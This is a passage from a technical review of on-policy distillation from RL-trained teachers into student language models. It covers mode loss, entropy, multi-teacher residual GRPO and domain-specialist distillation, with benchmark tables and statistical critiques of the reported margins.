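The student may fail to learn even a solution method that the teacher uses. In synthetic experiments, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) compares a teacher that has an extra skill with one that knows extra facts. Students of the teacher with the extra skill got over 95% of answers right on the training prompts, while students of the teacher with extra facts never got above about 30%. So under reverse KL, a solution method may be hard to pass on if it depends on a theorem the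 student doesn't know.

### Several solutions per problem

Zhou and Li used supervised training on Countdown to measure how much a student's variety depends on the variety in its examples. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model for the public GRPO run, on solutions found by their solver. The training set had 8,000 problems, none of them among the 135 test puzzles. Each problem came with up to one, two, four or eight solutions, depending on the run, spread over different openings. From each run they kept the checkpoint whose accuracy on separate validation puzzles was closest to the GRPO model's 0.429.

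| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage at 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution per problem | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
| Up to two | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| Up to four (three runs) | 0.269–0.333 | 0.916–0.928 | 0.709–0.779 |
| Up to eight | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Coverage rose from 0.471 with one solution per problem to 0.766 with up to eight, but four solutions did about as well as eight. Part of the rise comes from accuracy, which more than doubled. However, accuracy can't explain the contrast with GRPO, because the GRPO model had the highest accuracy and the lowest coverage.

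This is only indirect evidence about inheritance, since the teacher was a solver and not an RL-trained model. Even the student trained on one solution per problem had more coverage than the GRPO model. The solver's openings probably varied from problem to problem, whereas an RL-trained teacher would tend to repeat its usual ones, so its student could end up narrower. To test this directly on Countdown, researchers could train one student on correct solutions from the step-25 GRPO checkpoint and another on those from step 450, then use the solver to count the modes of both teachers and both students.

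Later reinforcement learning may undo the benefit of varied examples. Zhou and Li took a student that had learned from up to four solutions per problem and had a coverage of 0.709, then trained it with GRPO for another 500 steps. Over the last 100 steps, the entropy of its responses averaged only 0.085 nats, which means it was nearly certain of most tokens. They conclude that the narrowing had returned, but they don't report coverage for this run, so it's unclear how many solutions the student lost.

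### Entropy loss in on-policy distillation

A student can also become narrower than its teacher. Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, into the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Both models then answered AIME problems. The next-token distribution had an entropy of at least 1.0 nat, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely options, at 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's.

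Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to reverse KL. They compare the student with the teacher, so the result doesn't show how many such tokens the student had before distillation. They also measure uncertainty about the next token, which can fall without the model losing any method.

On-policy distillation usually combines reverse KL with training on the student's own text, and either could lower entropy. Zucchet and Linderman separated their effects by distilling Qwen3 teachers of three sizes into Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using each KL direction with both student-generated and teacher-generated text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than that of KL direction. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same for all three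 teachers.

Higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more solution modes. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training with forward KL has converged, the average entropies over the training text satisfy

H(S) = H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

The student's extra entropy therefore equals its remaining mismatch with the teacher. The student may put some of the extra probability on tokens that don't help solve the problem.

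A student with lower entropy can solve as many problems as one with higher entropy. *RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares a student trained with forward KL and one trained with reverse KL. At words typical of reasoning, the forward-KL student had an entropy of 0.952 and the reverse-KL student 0.629, yet both solved 92.68% of problems at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64). The difference in entropy may still matter for further training, because the forward-KL student finished 1.85 points ahead after a later round of reinforcement learning.

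Jin and colleagues also found little difference in pass@8 when they replaced reverse KL with forward KL throughout. On each of three small competition sets, the two students differed by one problem. Adding forward KL only where the teacher was uncertain worked better, raising average pass@8 on six benchmarks by 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 points for students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gain suggests that distillation had been discarding useful alternatives the teacher still had.

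### Does the student lose what its teacher lost?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to a fair test of inheritance in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They made three teachers by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three sets of math problems, then distilled each teacher on-policy into a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B. For comparison, they also used the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher on the same three sets.

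| Model | Average change from Qwen3-8B on AMC23 and AIME |
|---|---|
| RL-trained teachers | −11.43 points |
| Their students | −8.56 points |
| Students of Qwen3-32B | −2.96 points |

On the easier GSM8K and MATH500, the students of the RL-trained teachers reached 97% of their teachers' scores. On the harder competitions, the students' scores fell about three quarters as much as their teachers' had. Replacing the teachers with Qwen3-32B, which generally did better than Qwen3-8B, removed about two thirds of the students' loss, which suggests much of it came from the teachers. The narrow range of training problems is a likely explanation for the remaining 2.96 points. When Wang and colleagues combined a more capable teacher with broader data, the loss disappeared.

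The attribution is still rough, because Qwen3-32B differs from the RL-trained teachers in size and training as well as in what it retained. The teachers' loss also partly reflects how the benchmarks were chosen, since Wang and colleagues put a benchmark in the harder group if at least one of the three teachers scored at most 97% of the base model's score. The scores are average accuracies, so the students' scores could have fallen even if they could still solve all the same problems in all the same ways.

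Students can also miss part of what a teacher gained. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues used a model with 100 million parameters and artificial problems whose length they could control. The student acquired 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of the lengths used in distillation, but only 76% to 86% on longer ones.

In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) separately distilled two RL-trained teachers, JustRL and DeepScaleR, into DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model both teachers had started from. Distillation from JustRL raised the student's accuracy on the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026 from 20.9% to 37.1%. The original student could solve 73 of the 90 problems, but it could solve only 65 after distillation from JustRL and 63 after distillation from DeepScaleR. Neither distilled version solved any problem that the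 original student couldn't.

Those counts exaggerate the loss, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. When only the distilled student had solved a problem in 256 attempts, they gave the original student 768 more and reviewed its answers by hand. They gave the distilled student no extra attempts on the problems it had missed. Six of the 73 problems came from this one-sided search, so the real loss may be only a few problems. Researchers would also need to know whether the teachers fail on the same problems before blaming them for the loss.

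In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), another set of small students mostly became more accurate on problems they could already solve. The share of problems they could solve in many attempts changed by about 10 points or less in most settings and rose by up to 13 points in another setting. Song and Zheng also report mixed results, in which an advantage in pass@k sometimes grows with the number of attempts and sometimes reverses.

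A student can lose modes even when its teacher didn't start out narrow, so the loss alone doesn't show that the teacher was narrow. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) simulates a policy with 100 possible actions, in which two separate regions of actions earn the same reward. The teacher is a copy of the student that also sees one of the student's correct answers, and it raises the probability of similar answers. The student slightly favours one region, so more of those examples come from it, and by the end of training only that region remains. A KL penalty didn't prevent this at any strength tested, although GRPO with a penalty kept both regions.

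### When token scores reward bad text

A teacher's answers can be much better than its scores. Cui and colleagues also used Qwen3-4B to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base and limited responses to 8,192 tokens. Here are the results on the three AIME competitions.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
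| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The student learned to write long, repetitive text that its teacher almost never wrote. To find out why, Cui and colleagues ranked the original student's responses by average token score and divided them into tenths. With JustRL as the teacher, responses with higher scores were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the highest-scoring tenth was unusually long and repetitive and almost never correct. One response repeated "T 10" 2,043 times.

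A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. A teacher may be very unlikely to start such a loop, but once the student has written several copies, another copy becomes the most probable continuation. Each further repeat gets a good score, and thousands of these good scores outweigh the poor ones at the beginning.

Larger teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters caused similar failures. With the 4B teacher, ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on AIME and AMC23 from 10.2% to 13.2%. Giving the student supervised training first avoided the collapse and led to 16.4% accuracy, although that student also started out stronger.

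During the collapse, the student's responses to the same problem became much more alike. Someone who measured only their similarity could mistake this for mode loss passed down from the teacher. Reading the responses or checking whether they are correct would show the difference.

Some gains from on-policy distillation may not depend on the teacher's scores. Song and Zheng describe an experiment that trained a student only on the least probable fifth of its own tokens. Giving all of these tokens the same fixed negative score worked about as well as using the teacher's scores. In such cases the student may improve by avoiding its own unlikely tokens, and the teacher's missing modes would have little effect.

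### Solutions saved from the teacher's training

A teacher's training run produces many correct solutions before the policy narrows, and developers usually throw them away. Suppose a mode's share of correct answers falls steadily from 40% to zero during the run. The final teacher would never use that mode, but if developers had saved all the run's correct answers, nearly 20% of them would use it, or somewhat less if later steps produced more correct answers.

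In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) tested whether such solutions make good training data. They trained teachers with GRPO on mathematics and Python problems, saving 16 rollouts each time a problem came up. They then trained students with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters either on these saved rollouts or on new solutions from the final teacher. The table shows how the saved rollouts compared, averaged over students and benchmarks.

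| How they used the saved rollouts | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| One random correct solution per problem | −1.95 points | −4.44 points |
| Selected solutions, two training stages | −0.37 points | +0.89 points |

Random selection did worse, probably because many of the solutions came from early in training, when the teacher was weaker. The two-stage method starts with supervised training on problems for which every saved answer was correct. It then applies DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the other problems. The method roughly matched the usual one without generating new answers from the teacher. For one of the mathematics teachers, this avoided generating 58 million tokens.

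Saved rollouts can therefore replace the final teacher's solutions, but there is no sign that students learn much better from them. Because the experiments measured single-attempt accuracy, they don't show whether the students learned modes that the final teacher had dropped.

The selection rule makes that less likely. For each problem, it keeps the correct answer with the highest average token probability under the teacher. Tiwari and colleagues chose this rule because such answers also tend to be likely under the student, and in the supervised stage it raised MATH500 accuracy by 1.5 points over random selection. But because it keeps only one correct answer per problem and favours the teacher's most predictable text, it will often discard a rare method and keep a common one. Keeping several solutions that use different methods, as Re:Max does during training, would better test whether the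 archive can restore lost modes.

### Distilled students that keep more variety

A student that learns from an RL-trained teacher can end up less narrow than a model trained with reinforcement learning directly. In Zhou and Li's tests on six mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from text written by the RL-trained R1, had a first-calculation entropy of 1.24, compared with 0.74 for SimpleRL-7B. It was also slightly more accurate than SimpleRL-7B and solved more problems within 64 attempts. Its entropy also exceeded the 1.06 of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, but the two aren't directly comparable because the distilled model started from a mathematics version of Qwen2.5.

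Jin and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, training the same students either on text from Qwen3-8B or with GRPO. Across the six benchmarks, the 4B student had lower average accuracy when trained on the teacher's text than with GRPO (36.6% against 41.8%) but a higher pass@8 (58.0% against 56.5%). The two smaller students did better with GRPO on both measures.

Distillation can also reduce variety. It did so in Karouzos and colleagues' OLMo-3 reasoning model, at least in the meaning of the final responses. Neither that result nor Zhou and Li's shows how varied the teacher's responses were on the same problems. R1-Distill may have learned its range of openings from R1, or it may have kept openings from its own earlier training that R1 rarely uses.

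## Four complementary teachers distilled into one student

An RL-trained teacher can't demonstrate a solution method it no longer uses. In July 2026, Lu and colleagues proposed filling such gaps with more teachers. They trained four in sequence, each on problems the earlier ones seldom solved, and distilled all four into one student of the same size. The student was more accurate than the best teacher in mathematics, code and instruction following. It is less clear whether the teachers contributed different solution methods.

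### Training each teacher on what the others miss

The first stage, Residual GRPO, begins by training a teacher with ordinary GRPO on the full training set. Lu and colleagues then draw 16 responses from this teacher for every training problem, remove the problems where more than half are correct, and train a second teacher on the rest. A problem leaves the training set permanently once any teacher answers it correctly more than half the time.

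Every teacher starts from the same initial model rather than from the previous teacher, so later teachers can still use methods that an earlier one lost. Suppose some problems can only be solved by working backward, and the first teacher has stopped working backward. It fails those problems, so they stay in the training set, and the second teacher trains on them starting from a model that still sometimes works backward.

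But the cookie problem would not stay in the training set, because a teacher that always solves it with an equation scores close to 1.

Sixteen responses also give only a rough score. If every teacher solves a problem 40% of the time, there is a 14% chance that the first teacher scores above one half by luck, and a 37% chance that at least one of the first three does.

### Weighting four teachers on one problem

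The second stage is Teacher-Union On-policy Distillation. The student writes a response, and only teachers whose own success rate on that problem reaches a reliability threshold score its tokens. The student skips problems where no teacher reaches the threshold. A teacher with score s has weight exp(s/0.25) divided by the sum of exp(s/0.25) over all the reliable teachers.

Here are the weights for one problem with invented scores. Lu and colleagues don't give their threshold, so the example uses 0.25.

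| Teacher | Correct out of 16 | Score | exp(score/0.25) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.125 | not reliable | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| Third | 8 | 0.50 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| Fourth | 12 | 0.75 | 20.09 | 0.67 |

For each token the student writes, the loss is the weighted sum, over the teachers, of ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability). On average, this is a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences. It is minimized when the student's probabilities match the weighted geometric mean of the teachers' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. A geometric mean is low wherever any one teacher's probability is very low.

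Suppose one token determines whether a solution works backward or writes an equation. The fourth teacher works backward 60% of the time, and the second and third each do so 5% of the time. The student that minimizes this loss works backward 33% of the time, whereas an ordinary weighted average of the three teachers would give 42%.

Lu and colleagues add a term to protect such preferences, which they call Consensus-Residual Decomposition. It applies when at least two teachers are reliable and the best one leads the next by at least 0.2, as in the example. The method takes the best teacher's eight most probable next tokens and gives each token v an excess score:

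δ(v) = p_best(v) · max(0, ln[p_best(v) / p_peers(v)] − γ)

Here p_peers is a weighted average of the other reliable teachers' probabilities, and γ is a margin that the preference must exceed. Dividing the excess scores by their sum gives a target distribution q. The method then adds −0.05 · Σ q(v) ln π(v) to the student's loss, where π(v) is the student's probability of v.

In the example, with γ set to zero, the excess score for working backward is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) = 1.49. The equation scores zero because the fourth teacher uses it less than the other teachers do. The target is therefore to work backward every time, and the extra term moves the best student from 33% to 36%.

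That change is small, but the extra term has more influence on a mode the student has nearly dropped. If the student works backward only 0.1% of the time, the first loss raises the logit for that choice at a rate of 0.006 and the extra term at 0.050. Unlike the push from reverse KL, the push from the extra term doesn't fade as the mode becomes rarer.

The method's choice of best teacher is less dependable. Two teachers that each solve a problem exactly half the time will differ by chance by four or more correct responses out of 16 on about one problem in five, which is enough for the method to pick one as the best. The scores also come from solutions the teachers wrote entirely themselves, so they don't measure how well a teacher handles a student's partial work, which Ma, Liu and colleagues' teachers had trouble with.

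### The student's scores

Lu and colleagues trained a separate set of four teachers for each kind of task, starting from Qwen3-1.7B. They tested mathematics on seven competition sets: AIME 2024 to 2026, three rounds of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and AMC23. They tested programming on LiveCodeBench and instruction following on IFBench, which uses instructions that a program can check. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight responses per problem, except in the pass@8 column.

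| Model | Mathematics mean | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench pass@8 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 5.40 | 4.70 | 15.26 | 17.67 |
| First teacher | 15.47 | 19.23 | 31.75 | 26.67 |
| Second teacher | 16.37 | 17.55 | 31.00 | 24.17 |
| Third teacher | 16.01 | 18.50 | 34.31 | 25.21 |
| Fourth teacher | 15.80 | 16.11 | 29.19 | 24.92 |
| Student | 16.70 | 20.83 | 32.87 | 28.50 |

The student beat the best teacher by 0.33 points in mathematics, 1.60 in code and 1.83 in instruction following. With the larger Qwen3-4B, tested only on mathematics, the student scored 21.97 and the best teacher 20.55.

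On code, the student was more accurate than the third teacher but solved fewer problems within eight attempts (pass@8). Lu and colleagues don't report the student's pass@8 in mathematics, so readers can't compare the range of problems it solves with the range its four teachers solve together.

They also trained weaker versions of the student with parts of the method removed.

| How the student learned | Teachers | Mathematics mean |
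|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no extra term | 4 | 15.81 |
| Weights based on scores, no extra term | 4 | 15.99 |
| Full method | 2 | 16.10 |
| Full method | 4 | 16.70 |

All three reduced versions scored below the best teacher's 16.37. The extra term accounts for 0.71 points and the third and fourth teachers for 0.60, but scores on individual competitions vary far more. Adding the extra term raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 10.42% to 15.00% and lowered it on the February 2026 HMMT from 10.98% to 7.20%.

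### How far to trust the margins

The seven mathematics sets contain 223 problems, so each model wrote 1,784 responses. The percentages imply that the 1.7B student got about 324 of them right, about five more than the best teacher.

Scores on such small sets vary considerably even when the model doesn't change. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) tested one model on AIME 2024 16 times, using eight responses each time, and reported an average accuracy of 27.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Even if the standard deviation were only 1 point on each of the seven sets, sampling alone would give the difference between two models' average scores across the sets a standard deviation of 0.53 points, which is more than the student's lead.

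Retraining also adds variation. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.90 points in AIME 2024 accuracy across three GRPO runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different seeds, even with 32 responses per problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends averaging over several seeds on benchmarks of this size. Lu and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars, so the 0.33-point margin is not evidence that the student is better.

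Comparing the student with the best teacher puts the student at a slight disadvantage, because the highest of four noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. The student beat the average teacher by 0.79 points, which is still small.

The other margins are more convincing. The 4B student got about 26 more responses right than its best teacher and was ahead on AIME, HMMT and AMC23. LiveCodeBench is much larger, with about 1,055 problems judging by the percentages. Sampling noise in the difference between two models there has a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points, well below the 1.60-point lead. On IFBench, the student's 1.83-point lead is 44 more correct responses out of 2,400, and the standard deviation is at most 1.3 points. With only a single run of each, though, these results can't show how often the method would beat the best teacher if repeated.

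They also don't show that the improvement depends on having several teachers. The student benefited from four GRPO runs plus a round of distillation, while each teacher had one pass through its training problems. Lu and colleagues didn't distil the first teacher alone into a student, or give one teacher as much training as the whole procedure used. Either might have produced part of the gain.

### Thirty-two responses against eight

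The main evidence that the teachers complement each other is the set of problems they solve as a group. A union of teachers gets credit for a problem if any of them solves it. Lu and colleagues compared the union of their four residual teachers with a union of four teachers each trained on a random quarter of the problems. The average in the last column gives AIME, HMMT and AMC23 equal weight.

| Teachers in the union | AIME pass@8 | HMMT pass@8 | AMC23 pass@8 | Average |
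|---|---|---|---|---|
| First residual teacher only | 28.89% | 20.51% | 87.50% | 45.63% |
| First two | 35.56% | 26.97% | 92.50% | 51.68% |
| First three | 37.78% | 32.53% | 92.50% | 54.27% |
| All four | 47.78% | 37.58% | 92.50% | 59.29% |
| Four trained on random quarters | 33.33% | 32.22% | 92.50% | 52.68% |

Pass@8 here counts eight responses per teacher, so the four teachers together make 32 attempts at a problem, while the first teacher alone makes eight. Some of the rise from 45.63% to 59.29% would therefore appear even if all four teachers were identical.

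*F-GRPO* (2026) gives an idea of how much. It lists pass@k for single models trained with GRPO.

| Model | Attempts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 22.6% | 18.3% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 29.0% | 27.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 26.4% | 23.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32 | 37.7% | 33.3% | 86.7% |

On average, the extra attempts added 7.7 points for the first model and 10.6 for the second. If Lu and colleagues' first teacher gained as much, it would solve between 53% and 56% of the problems by itself, about as many as the random-quarter union or slightly more. The residual union would still be 3 to 6 points ahead. This is only a rough estimate because the models and training differ. Drawing 24 more responses per problem from the first teacher would test the estimate directly, without any training.

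Chen (2026) also ran an equal-sample comparison in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drawing 30 responses from each of three models for every problem in MATH-500. Calling the most efficient strong model three times solved practically as many problems as calling all three models once. But that model was already right 96% of the time, so the others could add little.

In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) tested a setting closer to the random-quarter union. They divided 2,000 training problems at random among several adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. They compared the union of these adapters with a single adapter trained on all the problems, and with an early copy of that single adapter, saved when it had trained for as many steps as one member of the union. Every method got 160 responses per test problem.

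The union of four adapters solved 1.2 to 4.8 points more problems than the fully trained adapter across four models, in mathematics and code. But it was within one point of the early copy, a single briefly trained model, in all eight comparisons. Much of the union's advantage therefore came from training each member less. Four partly trained teachers may look complementary for the same reason.

The fourth residual teacher's accuracy figures fit 16 responses per problem rather than eight. With eight responses to each of 30 problems, accuracy has to be a multiple of 1/240. This teacher's 13.54% on AIME 2024 corresponds to 32.5 correct responses out of 240, and four of its other scores also give counts ending in a half. The union's largest jump on AIME, from 34 to 43 of the 90 problems, came when this teacher joined. If the union counted all 16 of its responses per problem, the extra attempts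 contributed to that jump.

### The best of four noisy scores

Lu and colleagues also report a union accuracy. For each test problem, they take the score of the teacher that did best over eight responses, then average these scores across problems. The residual union reached 31.25% and the random-quarter union 28.54%, compared with 22.73% for the first teacher.

Choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose four identical teachers each solve a problem 12.5% of the time. If each gives eight responses, it gets one right on average, but the highest of the four counts averages almost two. The union would appear to solve the problem about 25% of the time, twice each teacher's true rate.

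The same effect can make teachers look specialized in particular competitions. Lu and colleagues average the highest teacher score on each of the seven mathematics sets and get 17.74%, which is 1.83 points above the average teacher. They read this gap as evidence of complementary abilities. The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so four equally able teachers would produce the same gap by chance if their scores on each set had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The score of the single model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* varied by about that much on AIME 2024 without any retraining.

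Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, devised a way to measure the effect. They used five GRPO versions of a 7B vision-language model that differed only in their seed, with 16 responses from each model to each of 240 geometry problems. They counted a problem as covered if a model solved it at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best of the five models for each problem appeared to raise coverage by 11.3 points over the best single model. They then randomly shuffled each problem's 80 right-or-wrong marks among the five models, which removes any real specialization. The gap was still 9.6 points on average.

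Choosing each problem's model using half of its responses and scoring it on the other half shrank the gap to 2.0 points. Real specialists did appear in another experiment, where two models were trained for longer on different datasets. The gap in that experiment was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling. So training on different problems can produce models with different strengths, which Residual GRPO relies on, but more than half of the apparent gap was still due to luck.

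The inflation can be smaller than this. In *The Capability Frontier* (2026), picking the best model for each problem from noisy scores overstated quality by an average of only 1.2%. The size of the inflation depends on how many responses each score is based on and how often the models succeed.

Lu and colleagues could apply the shuffling test to the responses they already have by randomly reassigning each problem's 32 marks among the four teachers. This would check the union's accuracy of 31.25% but not the pass@8 of 59.29%, because shuffling doesn't change whether any of the 32 responses is correct.

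### What the random quarters control for

The comparison with random quarters addresses much of both objections. Each union has four teachers, takes the best of four scores and, according to the stated protocol, uses 32 responses per problem. A larger budget and lucky scores should therefore raise both unions by similar amounts, so they don't readily explain why the residual union's pass@8 is 6.61 points higher. The difference comes mostly from AIME, where the residual union solved 43 problems and the random-quarter union solved 30. Both solved 37 problems on AMC23.

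A gap of 13 problems is also large compared with sampling noise. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* had a standard deviation of 5.5 points in pass@8 on AIME 2024. If each of the three years' problems had noise of that size, the difference between two unions would have a standard deviation of about four problems.

But the two sets of teachers didn't receive equal training. The four random-quarter teachers each made one pass through a quarter of the problems, which adds up to one pass through the full set. The first residual teacher alone made a full pass, and the other three added to that. Lu and colleagues don't report how many problems remained in the later rounds. If 60% of the full set remained in each, the residual teachers had 2.8 times as much training in total.

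Random quarters of the data also contain the usual mix of easy and hard problems, while the residual sets leave out the easy ones. A fairer comparison would train later teachers on random subsets the same size as the residual sets. Any advantage the residual union still had would then come from which problems its teachers trained on, though not necessarily from different solution modes.

### Different methods or harder problems

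Lu and colleagues attribute the union's growth to later teachers reaching solution modes that earlier ones missed. But the union could also grow if a later teacher used the same methods as the first and carried them out more reliably on hard problems, because its training focused on those.

Some experiments suggest that this happens. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares GRPO on a full training set with GRPO on only its hard problems, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on only the hard problems gave a higher pass@128 in all three comparisons, by 0.6 to 7.4 points. The paper attributes this to easy problems producing larger gradients and dominating ordinary training. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) also found the largest accuracy gains from training on the hardest examples.

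By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that training on the hardest problems lowered average scores by 1.1 to 11.2 points across three models, and that problems of medium difficulty worked best. The damage came from problems that the model never solved. Residual sets contain both medium-difficulty problems and problems that are never solved, since they keep every problem that no teacher has solved more than half the time. Removing the easy problems could therefore help later teachers even if some of the remaining ones are too hard to be useful.

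However, the teachers' own scores don't fit the idea that later teachers specialized in hard problems. On AMC23, the easiest of the mathematics sets, the first teacher's accuracy was 48.1%, and the later ones' was between 51.3% and 53.4%. On the six harder sets, the first teacher averaged 10.0% and the fourth 9.5%. But these differences are small enough to be mostly noise, and AMC23 may itself be hard compared with the training problems.

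Researchers could tell the explanations apart by comparing the modes of two residual teachers on Countdown or ModeBench problems that both solve. If the residual teachers' correct answers match as often as those of two teachers trained on the same problems with different seeds, the residual teachers differ in which problems they can solve, not in how they solve them.

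## Domain specialists merged into released models

Lu and colleagues trained each new teacher on the problems that earlier ones seldom solved. Developers of released models also distil several RL-trained teachers into one student, but each teacher specialises in a different subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. The method is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models trained with it. The number of teachers ranges from two in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) to more than ten for DeepSeek-V4, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

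### One teacher for each domain

Ma and colleagues describe Xiaomi's version, which has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a base model on example answers from every domain. They then train a separate copy of it for each domain with reinforcement learning, using a reward suited to that domain. Finally, the fine-tuned model from the first stage becomes the student. It writes one response to each prompt, and the specialist for that prompt's domain scores every token by the usual difference of log-probabilities.

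They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B in three domains. The last column below gives the share of the specialists' improvement that each method passed on to a single model, averaged over the domains.

| Model | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Specialist for each domain | 59.2% | 87.0% | 51.2% | 100% |
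| RL on all domains at once (mixed RL) | 58.2% | 84.8% | 48.8% | 88% |
| RL on one domain after another | 55.2% | 86.5% | 47.8% | 78% |
| Training on the specialists' text | 57.5% | 87.2% | 45.8% | 82% |
| Combining the specialists' weights | 56.7% | 87.0% | 48.8% | 86% |
| MOPD | 58.4% | 85.9% | 50.4% | 94% |

MOPD came first overall, but more than half of its lead over mixed RL comes from software engineering, where it solved eight more tasks out of 500 and each model tried each task once. A gap that small could be chance. MOPD also needed far fewer training responses than mixed RL, about 25,000 to 30,000 per domain in the two domains where it learned fastest. That excludes the specialists' own training, which used at least 150,000 responses per domain.

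In the much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the student scored slightly higher than its specialists on five of seven benchmarks and at most 2.2 points lower on the other two.

When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a stronger and much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student's mathematics score fell to 48.6%, below where it had started. With another version of the loss, it fell below 1%. The larger model's token probabilities were further from the student's from the start, with a KL divergence of about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. Ma and colleagues conclude that teachers should come from the same starting model as the student.

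### Motif 3 and Solar Open 2

*Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model whose seven teachers cover tool use, professional documents, software engineering, long texts, mathematics, code and science, and chat. Six learned through GRPO, and the software-engineering teacher learned from successful example solutions.

Before the reinforcement learning, the developers ran the model on each training prompt four to eight times and removed the prompts it never solved or solved too consistently. This should reduce the overtraining that Chen and colleagues blame for lost problems. But the developers didn't update the selection during the run, so prompts that became easy stayed in the training set.

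Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve specialists. Three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover preferences and alignment, including safety and knowing when not to answer. At every step, Upstage compares the specialist's and the student's probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, while Motif's specialists score only the tokens that the student samples.

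Neither team adds a reward for correct answers during distillation. Upstage argues that the reward would be largely redundant, because the specialists have already learned from such rewards. It accepts that omitting the reward gives up a chance for the student to surpass the specialists. By contrast, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adds an outcome reward to the specialist's score by default.

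Solar Open 2 does well against other companies' models of similar size, and Motif 3 is competitive with several larger ones. But their main results don't compare either student with its own specialists, so they don't show how much of each specialist's ability the student acquired.

### Modes lost within a domain

Sending every mathematics prompt to the mathematics specialist assumes that it is a reliable teacher throughout mathematics. Lu and colleagues measure each teacher's success on each training problem before using its scores. Routing by domain skips that check, and neither approach checks which solution modes a teacher still uses. If the mathematics specialist has stopped working backward, the other specialists can't teach the student that method, because they never score mathematics responses.

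*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) proposes having other specialists assess the same response. This might help, since a coding specialist that never trained on mathematics could still work backward as often as the shared starting model did. But the method uses agreement between specialists to decide how much credit each token gets, so it may not protect an approach that only one of them still uses.

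Upstage regards concentration as an advantage. Reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning that it draws the student towards continuations that the specialist teacher gives high probability, and Upstage calls this "exactly what capability transfer wants". That makes sense for a model that gets one attempt at each problem. But reverse KL discourages continuations that the specialist gives low probability, whether they are wrong or belong to a valid method that the specialist has dropped.

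An outcome reward can distinguish them, but a weak one wouldn't keep the dropped method from becoming less likely. Suppose the student opens the cookie problem backward with 110 + 5, the specialist scores that step −3.0, and the student goes on to reach the correct answer, 50. Each correct rollout in the earlier group of eight had an advantage of +0.58. Adding that advantage to the specialist's score with equal weight gives about −2.4, so the update still lowers the probability of the backward opening.

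Upstage reports that entropy fell during distillation without collapsing, and in Ma and colleagues' main runs it stayed near 0.30. Both measurements are averages over next-token choices, so a way of solving a problem could disappear without changing either much.

### Harder problems and combined tasks

Wang and colleagues used three RL-trained teachers, all mathematics specialists, that did worse than their starting model on AMC23 and AIME. A router that sent them AIME prompts because the subject was mathematics would have chosen teachers weaker than the student.

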